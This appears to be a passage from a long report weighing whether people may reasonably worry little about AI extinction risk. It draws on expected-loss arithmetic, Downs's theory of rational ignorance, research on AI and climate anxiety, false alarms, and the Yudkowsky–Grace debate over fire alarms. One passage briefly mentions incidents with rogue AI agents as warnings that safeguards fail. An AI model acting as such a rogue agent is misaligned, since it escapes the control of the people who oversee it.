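Reasoning from expected loss can lead to absurd conclusions if the possible harm has no limit. Suppose the future could hold ten thousand trillion people. A one-in-a-billion risk that they never exist would then be an expected loss of 10 million lives. The same reasoning could justify spending a large part of the national budget on a threat that was almost certainly not real, as long as the claimed harm was large enough.

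Counting only people alive today mostly avoids this problem, because no catastrophe can kill more people than there are. For the United States, a one-in-a-billion chance that everyone dies is an expected loss of about a third of one life. Eliminating that risk would be worth $4.8 million, less than many towns spend on a school building. The experts' estimates of 0.08 and 1 percent aren't tiny either, since governments routinely act on much smaller risks. None of the calculations depends on a probability near the 30 percent that the median American wanted before preventing extinction became society's highest priority.

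Even Priya, who thinks the chance of extinction is one in a million, should support a little spending. For Americans alone, that chance means an expected loss of 340 lives, and removing it would be worth about $4.8 billion. If a research programme could remove a tenth of the risk, she should support the government spending up to $480 million on it in total. That would pay for a fair number of researchers, but her estimate wouldn't justify putting AI ahead of health care.

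## Whether an individual may reasonably worry little

Even if society gives AI risk too little priority, it doesn't follow that each person should worry more. A school secretary who thinks there is a 5 percent chance that AI will cause human extinction may do nothing wrong by worrying about her grocery bill instead.

### What one voter gains by learning more

*An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy* (Downs, 1957) explains why ignorance of politics can be rational. Learning about an issue takes time. It might help a voter choose the better party, but she gains from choosing well only if her vote decides the election, which almost never happens.

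Suppose the better party's AI policy would lower every American's risk of death by 1 in 10,000. The policy is then worth $1,420 to her at the US government's value of a statistical life. If her vote has a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the election, her expected gain in dollars from voting for the right party is

$$\frac{1{,}420}{10{,}000{,}000}\approx 0.00014$$

or about a seventieth of a cent. An hour of reading costs far more than that.

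But Downs assumes that voters care only about what they get themselves. If a voter cares as much about each of the other 340 million people the policy would protect as she does about herself, the expected gain from voting for the better party is about $48,000. Even if an hour of reading about AI has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of moving her vote to that party, it is worth about $48, a fair return for the time. Most people care less about strangers than about themselves, which makes the gain smaller, and there is no gain if both candidates would do the same about AI.

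Downs also allows for exceptions, such as people who enjoy following politics and those who can influence many votes or lobby the government directly. A journalist or an engineer at an AI company therefore has more reason to learn about the risk than Ruth does. So does someone voting on a data centre in a small town, where one vote is much more likely to decide the result.

The argument justifies less than it seems to, because it applies only to information that people have to seek out. Many people heard the warnings of September 2026 without trying to, for example on the radio on the drive to work. The argument also doesn't justify ignoring what one already knows. Ruth can skip the research papers and still take seriously what she has already heard.

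Staying uninformed can be reasonable for each person but bad for everyone. A party that wants to win has to give an informed majority what it wants, so everyone would benefit from an informed public. But each citizen gets those benefits whether or not she informs herself, so each leaves it to the others. Downs calls becoming informed "collectively rational, but individually irrational". Governments solve similar problems by making everyone pay, as they do for national defence, but they can't easily force adults to study AI policy.

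The damage uninformed voters do depends on how they vote. Imagine a referendum on an AI safety law with a million voters, of whom 50,000 understand the law and all support it. If the other 950,000 choose at random, their votes nearly cancel out and the law practically always passes. If an advertising campaign turns 53 percent of them against it, their votes against exceed their votes for by 57,000, which outweighs the 50,000 informed votes, and the law fails. Downs expects such campaigns, because people with money can give voters only the facts that support their own side.

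On the other hand, Downs thinks governments pay extra attention to people who care enough about an issue to base their vote on it. A determined minority could therefore get results while everyone else worries little. The minority that cares this much about AI is still small. SmarterArticles reports that about 300 people joined a march in London on February 28, 2026, which the campaign group PauseAI called the largest AI safety protest yet. Even so, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill in September to ban artificial superintelligence.

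### Leaving it to institutions

Most people don't test their own drinking water. They leave the testing to an institution and stop thinking about it, which is sensible if the institution can do the job and someone would notice if it failed.

It is doubtful that AI meets the first condition. Evan Hubinger has said that Anthropic has no plan yet for controlling superintelligent systems. According to SmarterArticles, President Trump said on September 11 that he had no concerns about extinction and worried instead about losing the AI race, and he soon began calling the fears a hoax. He may be right, but a citizen who thinks the danger is real can't assume the government is dealing with it when the president says it doesn't exist.

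AI meets the second condition only partly. Incidents with rogue agents give some warning that safeguards are failing, as contaminated water samples do, but nobody could learn from a failure that caused extinction.

Most Americans don't trust their government to regulate AI responsibly, and even fewer trust the leaders of AI companies. Someone who distrusts both and ignores the problem has given up on it rather than delegated it to them. Giving up may still be reasonable if she can do nothing, but that is the previous argument again. Trust isn't enough to justify delegating, either. Most people in Singapore trust their government on AI, but it has no authority over companies in California.

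People could instead rely on AI safety researchers, some of whom used to want this. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, the field was founded on the idea that a small group of very clever people could quietly prevent disaster. These researchers feared that publicity would start a race to build superintelligence. The fear had some basis, since Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* helped motivate the founding of OpenAI. But Transformer argues that their silence left a vacuum that industry lobbyists and populist politicians are now filling.

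Voters could also take a shortcut by following a party or a group they trust. *When Ignorance Isn't Bliss*, an essay on political ignorance, argues that such shortcuts don't make up for what voters don't know and sometimes make things worse. They seem especially weak for AI, because half of Americans agree with neither party on it. Delegation can reduce the attention someone like Ruth must give AI to perhaps an hour before an election, but not to nothing, because she has to check now and then that somebody is doing the work.

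### What worry costs

Some people are already suffering from their fear of AI, though the cases reported here don't show how common this is. Coleman's magazine article *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat* (2026) cites a Silicon Valley therapist who now regularly discusses AI fears with clients, including some outside the technology industry. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which examines social media comments, lists distress from talk of existential threats among the harms of AI. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) describes a young person who read experts' warnings about extinction and began to panic about the future and fear for family members.

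In January 2025, Hajek, Zwar and colleagues asked 3,270 adults in Germany how much they agreed with 21 statements about being afraid of AI (*Translation and validation of the artificial intelligence anxiety scale in German*, 2025). People who were more afraid had more symptoms of depression ($r=0.32$) and general anxiety ($r=0.34$), and were slightly less satisfied with their lives ($r=-0.16$).

These correlations are modest. Even the largest means that fear of AI and general anxiety share only about 12 percent of their variation. People who are anxious about everything will also be anxious about AI, so the correlations may arise partly or wholly because general anxiety causes fear of AI. The statements cover learning to use AI, losing jobs, humanlike robots and AI getting out of control, but none mentions extinction.

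Research on climate anxiety is further along and finds links of about the same size. *A meta-analysis on the relationship between climate anxiety and wellbeing* (Gago, Sargisson and Milfont, 2024) combined 25 studies and found a correlation of −0.30 between climate anxiety and wellbeing. A larger analysis of 94 studies also found lower wellbeing among people with climate anxiety, but found that they did more about climate change, from saving energy at home to joining campaigns. Its lead author, Clara Kühner, says in *What is ‘climate anxiety’?* (Dunne, 2025) that climate anxiety is a healthy reaction to a real threat, but that people who lose sleep over it need help.

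Perhaps people can act without being anxious. Wolstenholme, Steentjes and colleagues tested this in *Examining the relationship between climate concern, climate anxiety and climate action* (2026), using two British surveys of 2,087 people in total. They measured concern by asking how worried people were and how serious and urgent they thought climate change was, and anxiety by asking how often thoughts of climate change disturbed people's sleep, concentration, work or social life. Respondents then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to take various actions in the next year.

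| Difference between respondents | Everyday actions, such as cycling | Activism, such as supporting protests |
|---|---|---|
| One point more concern (on a scale from 1 to 5) | +0.25 | +0.36 |
| Mild anxiety instead of none | +0.35 | +0.63 |
| High anxiety instead of none | +0.75 | +1.23 |

Among people with the same level of anxiety, those who were more concerned intended to do more, so losing sleep doesn't seem to be necessary for intending to act. But anxious people intended to do even more. Not all of the 14 percent in the high-anxiety group were badly affected, since an average answer just above "rarely" was enough to qualify.

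The link with anxiety is probably weaker than it looks. In an online panel, careless respondents who choose high numbers throughout would appear both very anxious and eager to go vegan. The survey also measured intentions, which are easier to state than to carry out. Wolstenholme and colleagues cite earlier studies with conflicting results. One, covering 32 countries, found that climate anxiety was linked to everyday environmental behaviour in 25 but to activism in only 12. Two American studies found no link, and an Australian one found that anxious people took less part in collective action.

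Worry about AI may produce less action than worry about the climate, because one person can do less about it. Someone worried about the climate can take the train, but avoiding chatbots does little to prevent extinction. *Artificial intelligence anxiety*, a psychiatric review, suggests that AI's effects cause more anxiety because individual users can't control them. Joining a campaign might help, since one study found that collective action weakened the link between climate anxiety and depression, while individual action did not. Nobody seems to have tested this for AI.

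The harm that worry does to a person is therefore a good argument against losing sleep over AI, but a much weaker argument against milder concern that leads someone to ask a candidate about AI but doesn't keep them awake.

### Alarms that came to nothing

People have often predicted disaster from new technology and been wrong, and some are tired of hearing such predictions about AI. In a blog post about Jacob Coxon's resignation, *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, Hamiel (2026) complains that the extinction scenario returns every time it seems to be dead. If most alarms are false, it may be reasonable to save one's attention by ignoring the next one.

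A record of false alarms supports only a limited conclusion. Suppose 20 similar alarms have all been false. If 14 percent of such alarms were real, a run of 20 false ones would still happen about one time in 20, so the record can't confidently rule out a rate that high. Ruling out 5 percent by the same standard would take 59 false alarms, and ruling out 1 percent would take about 300.

Past false alarms are also useful evidence only if they resemble the alarm about AI. Old fears that trains or television would ruin people's health are weak evidence about AI, because few of them came from the people building the technology or predicted the end of humanity. Nuclear weapons are a closer comparison, but the absence of a nuclear war so far doesn't show that the danger was imaginary. Some predicted disasters also don't happen because people act to prevent them. Little went wrong with computers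 on January 1, 2000, after programmers had spent years fixing how computers stored dates, but that outcome alone can't show how much of the work was necessary.

An accurate warning about an unlikely event will usually look like a false alarm. Hubinger puts the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10 percent. If the true figure is 10 percent, there is a 90 percent chance that it won't happen by 2036 and people will be able to say he was wrong.

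Nobody can look back on an extinction alarm that came true, so survivors will find that every past alarm was false, whether the dangers were tiny or enormous. Their survival can still be some evidence that the dangers were small. Suppose a woman in 1950 thinks a new weapon carries either no risk of extinction or a 20 percent risk in each decade. If the risk is 20 percent, humanity's chance of surviving five decades is $0.8^5\approx 0.33$. If she is still alive in 2000, she has some reason to favour the no-risk view, even though she could never have observed extinction. It is harder to say whether people born later can reason the same way.

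This problem is less serious for smaller risks. If each of five past dangers carried a 5 percent chance of extinction, humanity had a 77 percent chance of surviving all five, so its survival is weak evidence on either view. The problem is also less serious for disasters that leave most people alive to record them.

False alarms can use up people's patience, and the warnings of 2026 could do so. According to SmarterArticles, Coxon told the BBC that disaster could come within two years in the worst case, and in one scenario within six months to a year. If those dates pass without disaster, many people will probably remember a failed prediction and forget that it was a worst case. That is a reason for people who give warnings to say how likely the outcome is, but it isn't evidence that the danger is small.

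Experts have also underestimated how soon a technology would arrive. Yudkowsky (2017) notes in *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* that Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, but he and his brother achieved it two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that a uranium chain reaction was impossible, and three years later he oversaw the first one. These examples are hand-picked, like most lists of failed alarms, and they concern when a technology arrives rather than how much harm it does. Still, they are a reason to doubt anyone who is sure that dangerous AI is decades away.

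### Calm that people copy from each other

Ruth might also feel calm because the people around her are calm. Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, argues that this kind of calm is misleading. He cites a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. When students were alone, 75 percent responded to the smoke. When they were in groups of three, only three of the eight groups responded. When a student sat with two actors who pretended not to care, only 10 percent responded.

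If three students had each behaved as they would have alone, at least one would have responded in

$$1-0.25^3\approx 98\%$$

of the groups. Yudkowsky explains the difference by pluralistic ignorance, in which people hide their own unease and mistake other people's hidden unease for real calm. In his view, a fire alarm works mainly because it tells everyone that they can leave without looking foolish. It is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming from under a door.

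He predicts that no such signal will come before artificial general intelligence, AI that can think about as broadly as people do. People will be able to dispute the significance of every advance, because they can always decide that the task was easier than they had thought, as many did when a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997. Someone who waits until everyone agrees it is time to act will therefore wait too long.

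Katja Grace, who runs the large survey of AI researchers, disagrees about how groups respond to danger. Grace (2021) points out that people often ignore real fire alarms. In a filmed repeat of the smoke experiment, people sitting with calm actors stayed even though an alarm was ringing. She accepts that embarrassment may make groups react too slowly but doubts that it paralyses them, because evidence accumulates and a few people risk looking foolish by speaking early, which makes it easier for others to follow.

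The events of 2026 look more like Grace's account. Awareness of AI as a possible cause of extinction had been rising for years before September. Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon the day after Coxon resigned, and the AI executives' calls for slower development followed within days. Yudkowsky had written that any general panic would be a coincidence, set off by a Hollywood film and focused on fairly trivial dangers. The people who set off the alarm in September worked at a leading AI company and were talking about extinction. But most of the public didn't panic, so his prediction hasn't strictly failed.

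Yudkowsky's main claim has held up better, since no event in 2026 settled the matter for everyone. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute called Terminator scenarios a distraction from real issues, and the president dismissed the danger altogether. Yudkowsky also imagined future sceptics pointing out that no AI could write a computer science paper or hold a sensible conversation. AI can now do both, and people still disagree about how dangerous it is.

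There is less evidence that pluralistic ignorance kept the public calm in the first place. If it had, we would expect people to underestimate others' worry, but Americans in Rethink Priorities' 2023 poll overestimated it. The idea may fit people inside AI companies better. Coxon told the BBC that colleagues were frightened and quietly making contingency plans, and that some had looked at rural property. This is one person's account, and the companies had another reason to keep quiet, since any company that slowed down alone would fall behind.

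Ruth can't learn much from how relaxed her colleagues seem if they are copying one another, but copied calm isn't evidence of danger either. The smoke in the experiment was harmless, so the students who stayed in their seats were safe. Yudkowsky suggests that people who feel too uncertain to act imagine that everyone else shared their estimate and thought it right to act on it. Ruth is ranking AI low partly to fit in if she would then move it into her top two issues, but the ranking is her own if she would still choose grocery prices and her mother's care home.
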